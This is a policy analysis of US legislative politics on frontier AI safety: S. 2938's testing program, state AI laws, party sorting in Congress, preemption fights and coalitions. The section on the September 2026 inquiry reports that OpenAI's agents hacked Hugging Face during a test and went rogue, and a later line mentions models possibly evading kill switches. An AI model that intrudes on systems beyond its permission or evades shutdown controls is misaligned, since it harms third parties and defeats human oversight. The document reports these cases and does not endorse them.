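Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so a three-month training run would be well over the threshold.

The company's duties might start before the 29th day, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system. But a system counts as advanced only once its training has used that much computing power, so the department or a court would have to decide when the duties begin.

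The company would have to take part in the program and hand over what the Secretary requested. This could include the model's code, its training data, its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. These are a developer's most valuable secrets. The bill provides for classified testing but has no specific rules on how the department must protect the weights. This should worry safety advocates as well as the company, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

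After testing, the department would give the company a formal report on the risks it found. The company could then release the model even if the report was alarming. The bill bans deployment by a developer that has not taken part in the testing or has withheld requested materials, but it sets no score that a model must reach. Deployment includes open-source release but not use inside the company, though a company would still have to take part in testing for a model it kept to itself.

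If the company refused to hand over the weights and released the model anyway, it would owe at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

Reason describes the process as testing and approval before deployment, and quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The text gives the department no explicit power to approve or reject a model, but it sets no deadline for finishing the tests and doesn't define "participate", so officials could probably delay a release by asking for more. *Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reaches a more careful version of Ball's conclusion. It argues that the bill grants no formal regulatory power, but that the duty to provide information, backed by a fine, makes it regulation in practice and would surely grow into more. It also notes that the bill provides no new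 funding, which makes the 90-day start look optimistic.

### Why each senator wants it

When they introduced the bill, both senators mentioned national security or infrastructure, along with civil liberties and labor. In a statement from his office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said Congress must not let these "take a back seat to AI". On social media, he put American jobs first. Blumenthal stressed that companies had rushed unsafe products to market without basic testing, and said the program would help the public enjoy AI's benefits while avoiding many of its pitfalls.

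Hawley and Blumenthal agree most fully in their distrust of large technology firms. At the committee vote on the GUARD Act, Hawley complained that the richest companies in history operate "without a modicum of accountability" (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). Blumenthal drew the same lesson from social media. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he said in remarks his office published under the title *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. He predicted that the companies would fight the bill behind the scenes with lawyers and lobbyists, whatever they said in public.

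The two senators differ more over what they think AI threatens. Blumenthal mostly makes a consumer-protection case, treating AI as another industry that needs inspection. Hawley focuses on how AI affects the standing of working families. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* quotes his reply to the promise that AI will strengthen families and workers: "that's a choice, not an inevitability". A Republican who dislikes federal regulators could accept that argument, particularly when the remedy is a lawsuit. The list of adverse incidents in S. 2938 covers both senators' concerns, so a senator who would accept tests for sabotage or bioweapons must also accept federal studies of what AI does to the labor market.

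Hawley also has to manage his relationship with Trump. When Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models, Hawley supported it and added, "I would go farther." According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, he wanted Congress to make such reviews mandatory by passing S. 2938. Presenting the bill as the next step after Trump's policy let Republicans back it without criticizing the president, but this became harder after Trump's "hoax" post in September.

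### The inquiry and the letter of September 2026

Until 2026, Hawley talked about AI mainly in terms of children, jobs and corporate power. That year, an incident at OpenAI led him to raise the risk of extinction publicly as well. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. He told Altman that it would cover the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

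Hawley's letter cited three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that the letter set out 16 questions for OpenAI to answer by 1 October. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" because the company had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. But the letter closed with who is liable when AI goes rogue, a familiar concern for Hawley. In his account, catastrophic AI risk follows from ordinary corporate misconduct, so he has not had to choose between the two issues.

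Blumenthal's fellow Democrat Chris Van Hollen of Maryland separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

Days later, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938 in a letter obtained by Solender. They wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and argued that the hacking incidents had removed any doubt that AI agents could do serious damage. However, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before the midterm elections essentially gone. On 16 September a coalition that included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards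 in a letter published by ARI (2026). S. 2938 would only have the Energy Department recommend standards.

At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, the other Republicans mostly sided with Trump. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, came closer to Hawley's position by asking witnesses about transparency and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described Hawley as at odds with much of his party. Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for S. 2938.

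Hawley and Murphy introduced their bill on hacking by AI agents around the same time. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would create both civil and criminal liability. One of the witnesses, the law professor Paul Ohm, had explained that existing law might fall short because prosecutors in hacking cases may have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human hackers in mind. Ohm wanted Congress to go further than Hawley and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if the developer took reasonable care.

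### What the alliance proves

Hawley's S. 2938 had two cosponsors in June 2026, Blumenthal and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's page *S. 2938*. The three sponsors were thus two Republicans and one Democrat. The Commerce Committee had taken no action on the bill since receiving it, and Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to sponsor or cosponsor it. PolicyRisk, another tracker, lists no roll call votes, and no report published by early December 2026 mentions a committee or floor vote.

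Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor of S 2938 on 19 March 2026. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), from Chemical Facility Security News, said her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, unless industry opposition stopped it. Her support is hard to interpret, however, because a day earlier she had released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented the draft as a way to put Trump's call for a single national rulebook into law. She evidently saw no conflict between supporting Trump's AI policy and supporting mandatory federal testing.

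The hopeful reading of the partnership is that AI safety has real support in both parties. The partnership has lasted more than three years and continued through a change of president. *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (Axios) described S. 2938 as a sign that senators of both parties still wanted to address AI's biggest risks despite White House warnings about regulation. Reason, which dislikes the bill, also said that Republican support for it could mean Congress was ready to tighten rules on the industry. Some Republicans had backed a milder version of the idea before Trump returned to office. In 2023, Marsha Blackburn and John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, joined Democrats on a bill to improve the government's own capacity to test AI (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation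 Systems*, 2023).

On a skeptical reading, Hawley and Blackburn are exceptions among the Senate's 53 Republicans. Hawley is the Republican on all six bills in the table, which have four different Democratic partners, so the number of bills reflects his energy more than his party's views. A headline in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) called consensus "elusive as Trump remains opposed to regulation".

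The cosponsor count is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. Only one Democrat had signed on by June, yet Democrats at the September hearing focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews, so a low count doesn't show that Republicans reject mandatory testing. Senators often decline to cosponsor a bill because they prefer their own or see no chance of a vote. The lack of a vote is also weak evidence, because even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed over the years, including a children's internet safety bill with support in both parties, according to the ABC News report.

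Republican senators' actions when they have to take a position are better evidence. Every Republican on the Judiciary Committee voted for the GUARD Act, against the industry's wishes. At the hearing on rogue agents, most of Hawley's Republican colleagues talked about China instead of his proposals. Republicans thus seem quite willing to regulate AI to protect children, but firm support for mandatory testing of frontier models comes from only two senators. A few others are curious about milder steps.

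The support of just two Republicans, Hawley and Blackburn, can still matter for public opinion. It lets advocates truthfully tell voters that AI testing has supporters in both parties, and this kind of message weakened the effect of party cues in Bolsen, Druckman and Cook's experiment. The two senators' support probably helps safety advocates more in persuading voters than in winning Senate votes.

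S. 2938 expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so the senators would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the Senate and Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair, but Blumenthal's party will be able to schedule the vote the two men asked for in September. A roll call would show how many other Republicans accept mandatory testing.

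## Votes, bills and statements by legislators

State legislatures have already held many of the AI votes that Congress keeps putting off. Most of the early ones were about particular uses of AI, such as in job interviews and bail decisions, not catastrophic risk, but they show what kind of AI bill divides the parties.

### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, 2019 to 2022

In December 2021, the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed a survey about AI to the country's 7,355 state legislators. Their paper *How new issues become polarized* combines the answers with case studies of AI laws in three states, based on testimony and votes.

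The 129 offices that answered, in 44 states, mostly agreed about the problem. Sixty-five percent wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than fairly easy to address. They disagreed about what government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans chose formal regulation, and most other Republicans preferred that government monitor AI and offer incentives. Republican support for building up the government's own expertise, which it needs to test frontier models for safety, was also about 31 points lower.

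Only about 2 percent of the legislators replied, and none were from California or Texas. A third of the respondents, about 43 people, were Democrats, so the findings of agreement are less certain than they look. With samples this small, the true difference behind a measured 6-point gap could easily be zero or 20 points. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is too large to attribute to chance. Still, legislators who answer an optional survey on AI may not resemble those who ignore it.

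Jacobson and colleagues identify four factors that can make an AI bill partisan: how its sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who lobbies and testifies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

| Law | What it did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimously in favor |
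| Illinois, 2019 | Required notice and consent when AI reviews a job applicant's video interview | Both parties in favor |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers report the race and ethnicity of the applicants AI screens | Some Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their use of AI and data for discrimination | On party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans on both sides |

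Transparency requirements won support from both parties, but provisions on racial bias divided them. Idaho's bill at first required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents called bias a theoretical problem, and the bill only narrowly passed out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement but kept the part that let the public see how the software worked, and nobody voted against the revised bill. In Illinois, a 2019 law on notice and consent passed easily, but a 2021 amendment on race lost some Republican votes, even though it only required employers to report statistics.

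Lobbying also mattered. The bail industry helped write Idaho's bill because the software threatened its business. Ten insurance associations opposed Colorado's insurance bill or demanded major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. A year later, six academics testified for the state's facial recognition bill and only two witnesses testified against it, one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one, although it was arguably stricter. At least in Colorado, Republican opposition seems to have depended more on whom a rule would burden, and on whether the debate was about race, than on how strict the rule was.

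Like the bills that passed easily, a bill on loss of control or AI-designed weapons addresses a new problem that the parties have not long fought over. But Clearview was a young company with little lobbying experience, and AI developers' lobbying has since become much better organized.

The study's main warning is that early agreement on AI may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which the two parties accepted light rules for opposite reasons. Republicans may have seen a notice requirement as an easy way to approve of AI and prevent tougher laws, while Democrats may have seen it as a first step toward those laws. Such agreement ends when someone proposes the tougher laws, as it began to in Illinois. By this reasoning, many Republicans who would let developers publish their own safety plans would object to mandatory tests or licenses.

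*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* has larger samples, of 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. The researchers surveyed different people each year, and the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant, so the narrowing may be partly due to chance. But the results show no sign of sorting, even though AI became far more prominent that year.

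In the same survey, AI safety rules were only mildly partisan among local officials. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, Republicans rated rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair" about 0.6 points lower than Democrats did on a five-point scale. The gap was about 1.3 points for higher corporate taxes and 1.7 for a universal basic income. The gap on safety alone may have been smaller than 0.6 points, because the question also mentioned fairness, which had split legislators in Illinois and Colorado.

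### The frontier AI laws

California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in each state and could have passed these laws alone, so we can't infer Republicans' views from their passage.

In June 2025 the New York Senate passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act 58–1, and the Assembly passed it 119–22. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and at least 16 of the 47 Republicans in the Assembly must have voted for the bill. These votes are the best evidence that a law about catastrophic AI risk can win Republican votes on the floor of a legislature.

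The New York vote is limited evidence of Republican support for AI safety. Republicans are a small minority in the state's legislature and could not have stopped the bill, so they risked little by voting yes. They also voted before Trump attacked state AI laws in December 2025 and called AI risk a hoax in September 2026. A better test would be a frontier AI bill in a state that Republicans control, where their votes would decide the outcome.

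### Sorting Congress into camps

For Congress, the most systematic evidence is a database that Anusha Mathur compiled for NOTUS in mid-2026. Mathur collected members' public statements and bills on AI and classed 256 members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and less than 15 percent were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and less than 15 percent were positive. (The published counts of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and 3 independents add up to 255, but one missing member hardly affects the percentages.)

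Among members of Congress who speak about AI, excluding those with mixed views, about four in five are either Republicans who are positive about it or Democrats who are critical of it. By that measure, members who speak about AI have largely sorted by party.

Legislators have sorted by party on AI in general, though, not necessarily on AI safety. Mathur's examples of members critical of AI include sponsors of a bill to protect state AI laws, and the positive examples include Senator Mike Lee of Utah, who wrote an article calling for faster permits for AI infrastructure. A senator could easily want both more data centers and government testing of frontier models for dangerous abilities. The database would probably class that senator as positive or mixed, and a reader interested in safety would miss a likely vote for testing.

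Mathur calls the method inherently subjective and emailed every member to check the results. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Anxious Democratic press staff contacted Mathur to say that "critical" was an oversimplification. Representative Dave Min of California, for example, had warned that AI could lead to a revolution, but his office sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". Mathur's first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, which would have brought it to close to 70 percent of Democrats, about as lopsided as the Republican figure. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive.

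These complaints are evidence that hostility to AI has not become a mark of being a Democrat, because politicians don't usually go to reporters to reject a position that signals party loyalty. Republicans seem much more comfortable with their party's position. The AI industry's campaign spending may explain some of the Democrats' caution, and some Democrats also worry about falling behind China.

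The database covers fewer than half of the 535 members of Congress. Those who have said nothing about AI probably hold weaker views, so Congress as a whole is likely less divided than the members in the database. The Republicans in the database also sound less extreme than their label suggests. Tom McClintock of California wrote that less government involvement would be better, but none of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation.

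### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Democrats interviewed by NOTUS remember 2023 and 2024 as a time of cooperation. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who served on the 2024 House task force, says all 24 members backed the recommendations in its 253-page report. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, thinks Trump's hands-off approach ended that cooperation.

The disagreement in Congress began before Trump returned to office, however. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee took up a bill by its Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell of Washington, and the Republican Todd Young of Indiana to authorize the government's AI Safety Institute. Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, filed dozens of amendments to the bills before the committee, including one that would have replaced this bill entirely, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). Senators were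 already fighting over the text of a law while the task force was still working on the recommendations its members agreed on.

Still, the task force's two chairs, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California, have each since written a frontier AI bill with a member of the other party. Obernolte's bill, written with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would make large developers publish safety frameworks that address whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reports that the preemption has made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, although Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI. Trahan says the bill should "just be the start". Obernolte wants uniform, light rules and Trahan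 wants a first step, so their agreement on one bill fits what Jacobson and the Schiffs mean by a pseudo-consensus.

The bill by Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran fits that theory less well. It would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to introduce his own kill switch bill on 16 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Ordering a company to shut down its main product is one of the harshest powers a government could have, yet Republicans in both chambers are sponsoring kill switch bills. One likely reason is that the government would use a kill switch only after something had gone badly wrong, whereas licensing or routine testing would make companies go through officials before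 every release.

None of these bills was close to passing in September. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026), but the ones that have advanced furthest mostly concern sexual images. The Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate pictures published without consent, passed the House 409–2. In January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit fakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026). These votes show that both parties will regulate some uses of AI, but they don't show that both would regulate frontier models.

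### The fight over state laws

Preemption has split Republicans more than any other AI issue. In May 2025, the House Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws after a 26-hour session (Privacy Daily, *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*, 2025). Republicans had put the ban into Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Cruz made it a condition for states to receive a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure. The Texas Tribune (2025) described a "rare alliance" of Democrats and hardline Republicans against the plan.

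Marsha Blackburn negotiated a softer version of the ban with Cruz. Opponents argued that it would still hurt consumers by limiting what states could do, and Cantwell called it a giveaway to tech companies, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the ban.

That vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Cruz was one of the 99, but by September he had promised to revive the ten-year ban, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. Mathur writes that Senate Republicans almost seemed to have no choice because so many people had condemned the House proposal. Senators would not defend a ban that blocked state laws without putting a federal safety standard in their place, but the vote leaves open how many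 would reject preemption that came with such a standard.

Some Republicans outside Congress also fought the ban. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas state representative, wrote his state's main AI law, which a Republican legislature had passed and the ban threatened. He took his objections to Senator John Cornyn and to Cruz's staff. Right after the vote, he was planning to meet Democrats from Maryland and Vermont to continue their work in a multistate group on AI, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025).

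Republican leaders tried again that fall to pass preemption, this time as part of the annual defense bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. In it he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects.

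Republicans still struggled to agree on AI legislation. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reports that Trump met Cruz and Blackburn in the summer of 2026 but did not endorse Blackburn's package of AI bills. Cruz had reportedly been considering a committee session on AI for 29 July, but he still had no bill that he, Trump and Blackburn all supported.

Proposals to block state AI laws have become narrower since 2025. The ban proposed that year would have lasted ten years and covered nearly all state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan propose a three-year ban that covers only laws on AI development. The Senate draft of September 2026 would have blocked only state laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The newer proposals also offer federal safety rules in exchange, which is why some Democrats are willing to discuss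 them.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

The talks among Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were the best chance of a frontier AI law in 2026. Thune and Klobuchar had already moved a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week.

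*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the draft would give developers of the most advanced models a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm (a "duty of care"). The negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it deemed unsafe, and companies could contest such a decision in federal court. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of a company's precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Hawley's bill, S. 2938, contains no explicit power to block a model that has gone through testing. The Senate's Republican leader and the Republican chair of its Commerce Committee were therefore discussing something tougher, at least on this point,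 than the best-known Republican critic of the industry had proposed.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. In Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Cruz said he was frustrated that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could now take up a bill only after the election.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September, a day after the optimistic story, that the negotiators were divided partly over how far the bill should go. Cruz publicly described the bill as a response to biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power to give the government to block a model's release.

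Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had given the negotiators her views, but by mid-September she was not part of the talks, according to Roll Call. She wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and she opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was weak. A bill she opposed could have lost the support of many other Democrats.

On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and said the government already had great power over AI companies. Rozen took this to suggest that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. The next day John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no solution ready for a vote. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch. Few senators want to take a difficult vote on a bill that a president of their own party seems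 likely to veto.

Gold had reported the disagreements three days before Trump's post, so Trump's opposition can't have started them. But it probably made them harder to resolve, by removing the main reason for Republicans to compromise. Congress also had little time to resolve them, because the House planned to meet for only one week before the election and the Senate for three.

The senators' bill may also have stalled for a reason that had little to do with party. They were close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Punchbowl News's sources, as relayed by Newsquawk. Anthropic is the developer most closely associated with safety, so its objections could have worried senators in both parties.

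The collapse of the bipartisan negotiation is therefore weaker evidence of partisanship than it might seem. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers that month were more willing than before to regulate AI development, though a law was unlikely to pass quickly.

### Plans for the new Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Cantwell, a critic of the September draft, is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so she will probably decide what replaces it. In October she published a framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI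 Harms*).

In late November, Senate Democrats were debating the fastest way to set up guardrails for AI, and one senator proposed a select committee, a special panel devoted to the subject, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A select committee could bring together members who now work on AI in several committees, but it could also take time to set up.

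A Democratic majority would find it easier to investigate than to pass laws, because it could usually issue subpoenas alone, while a law on frontier models would still need some Republican votes in the Senate. Democrats in line to chair committees have promised inquiries into AI companies, chip exports, data centers and the industry's ties to the White House. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that Democrats would need to plant new forests to print all the subpoenas. Hearings on the Trump administration's dealings with AI companies would probably make AI a more partisan subject just as Democrats start looking for Republican votes for a law.

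Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. That seems right, because Democrats who control Congress have less reason to give up state laws unless Republicans accept a strong federal standard in return.

### Risk, tools or state power?

The parties disagree most consistently over policy tools, as state legislators did in 2021, local officials in 2022 and 2023, and senators in 2026. Senators Cruz and Cantwell describe nearly the same dangers. Cruz wants a law about biological and nuclear threats, and Cantwell wants tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks. But they differ over who should check the models and how much authority the checkers should have.

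Republicans accept some strong measures, such as the kill switch bills, but resist standing supervision, in which a company has to satisfy officials even when nothing has gone wrong. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who is leaving the Senate, rejected Trump's "hoax" description but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law. Most Democrats who speak about frontier AI want independent checks from the start. This is a serious difference for AI safety because a kill switch is of little use if nobody has tested whether a model can evade it.

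Few legislators in either party say that catastrophic AI risk is imaginary. Trump says it is, and Speaker Mike Johnson says the industry's warnings are overstated. But Thune, the most powerful Republican in the Senate, told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without losing the AI race. Republican leaders have not settled on one view of the danger, so Republican voters who look to them for guidance hear conflicting views.

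The dispute over federal and state power mostly follows from the dispute over tools. Republicans often defend state power against the federal government, and Democrats often want national standards. Many have switched sides on AI because the strictest laws on frontier models come from Democratic states. They would probably switch back if Congress passed a strict law and Texas wanted a looser one. Capriglione, an exception, defended his state's law against his own party's senators.

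The divisions among Democrats will matter more once Democrats are writing the bills. Trahan would give up state laws for three years in exchange for a modest federal standard, Cantwell wants a strong standard before giving up any state laws, and Sanders and Casar would halt advanced AI development. Trahan also wants the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety in public and would keep it out of "the national security apparatus", while Cantwell wants testing at the national laboratories, several of which design nuclear weapons. Republicans such as Obernolte and Moran can work with some of these Democrats but not others, so the number of Republican votes for a safety law in 2027 will depend partly on which Democrats write it.

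## Populist conservatives, progressives and the 2026 campaign

Republicans in Congress who want strict rules for frontier models have few allies among their colleagues but more outside Congress. Populist conservatives, the part of the right that distrusts large technology companies and accepts government limits on them, have repeatedly signed AI statements with labor unions, progressive groups and AI safety organizations. In May 2026, dozens of them asked Trump for mandatory AI testing. Groups focused on AI spent more than $70 million in the campaign before that November's congressional elections.

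### The joint statements

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, released the first of these statements on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signers including Steve Bannon, Trump's first-term chief strategist and now host of the *War Room* podcast, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties.

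*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the call for a ban and adds much more detail. Its 33 principles include off-switches for powerful systems, safety tests for chatbots before release, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. On the right, its backers include the Institute for Family Studies and Humans First, a conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party movement. On the left, they include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. Safety groups such as ControlAI, Encode and Pause AI also signed. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, says the coalition drafted the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute had recently launched its own advertising campaign of up to $8 million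 in five states.

These signatures are decent evidence that worry about AI had not become a mark of party identity among activists, because people usually avoid endorsing positions associated with the other party. They are weaker evidence of a working coalition, because signing takes little effort and the declaration leaves out much that would have divided the signatories. It has no principle on racial bias, which split state legislators, or on data centers or federal preemption. It calls for AI's benefits to be "shared broadly" but doesn't mention taxes, and it calls for independent oversight without specifying who should provide it.

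### Shared rules, different reasons

| Issue | Populist conservatives | Progressives | A rule both can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Lost work harms families and the standing of workers | Owners will keep the gains while workers pay | Employers report layoffs due to AI |
| Children | Chatbots intrude on the family | Companies sell children unsafe products | Companies are liable for harm to children |
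| Religion | A machine made to replace people insults human dignity, or is an idol | Rarely a main argument | No legal personhood for AI |
| Data centers | Republican leaders are ignoring their own voters' anger | Construction should wait for laws that protect the public | Limits on building |
| Corporate power | Unelected elites are experimenting on the public | Oligarchs are deciding humanity's future | No exemption from regulation |
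| Loss of control | Dangerous AI threatens American security | Companies can't control what they build | Independent checks before release |
| A pause | No superintelligence until it is safe, and approval for each dangerous model | An immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | No race to superintelligence |

Agreement on children looks the most durable, with conservatives and Democrats making different arguments that lead to the same lawsuits. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families, while Democrats have found that campaigning against chatbots feels like taking on the tobacco industry in the 1990s.

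Populist conservatives and progressives have a harder time agreeing on jobs. Both would make companies disclose layoffs, but disclosure doesn't help people who have been laid off. The obvious next steps are taxes on AI companies and payments to workers. Republican and Democratic local officials differed most on these policies in 2022 and 2023, far more than on AI safety. The Economic Policy Institute published a joint letter about workers in federal AI law. Unions and safety groups such as Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute signed it, but Humans First and the Institute for Family Studies did not.

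Religion could divide the alliance on whether to build superintelligence at all. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of "false god". Someone who thinks building a superhuman mind is idolatry has reason to oppose it even if engineers prove it safe, while a progressive who mainly objects to billionaires owning such a system might accept a safe one under public control. Both can support the October statement without settling this disagreement, because nobody has yet shown how to make superintelligence safe.

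Religious language may still help safety advocates reach people. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate "moral discernment", and 44 percent agreed with Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The pope had an advantage, though, because in the quotation he called for virtue and didn't propose a law.

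Data centers have produced the most visible cooperation. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon both oppose them. Humans First has organized protests, and its spokesman Chris Barron told Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand" on the issue. But people with anti-Trump signs also came to the protests, and critics called the group a fake grassroots organization aligned with the left. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, conservative outlets disowned the group. A populist conservative who works with progressives thus risks losing the conservative credentials that make the alliance valuable.

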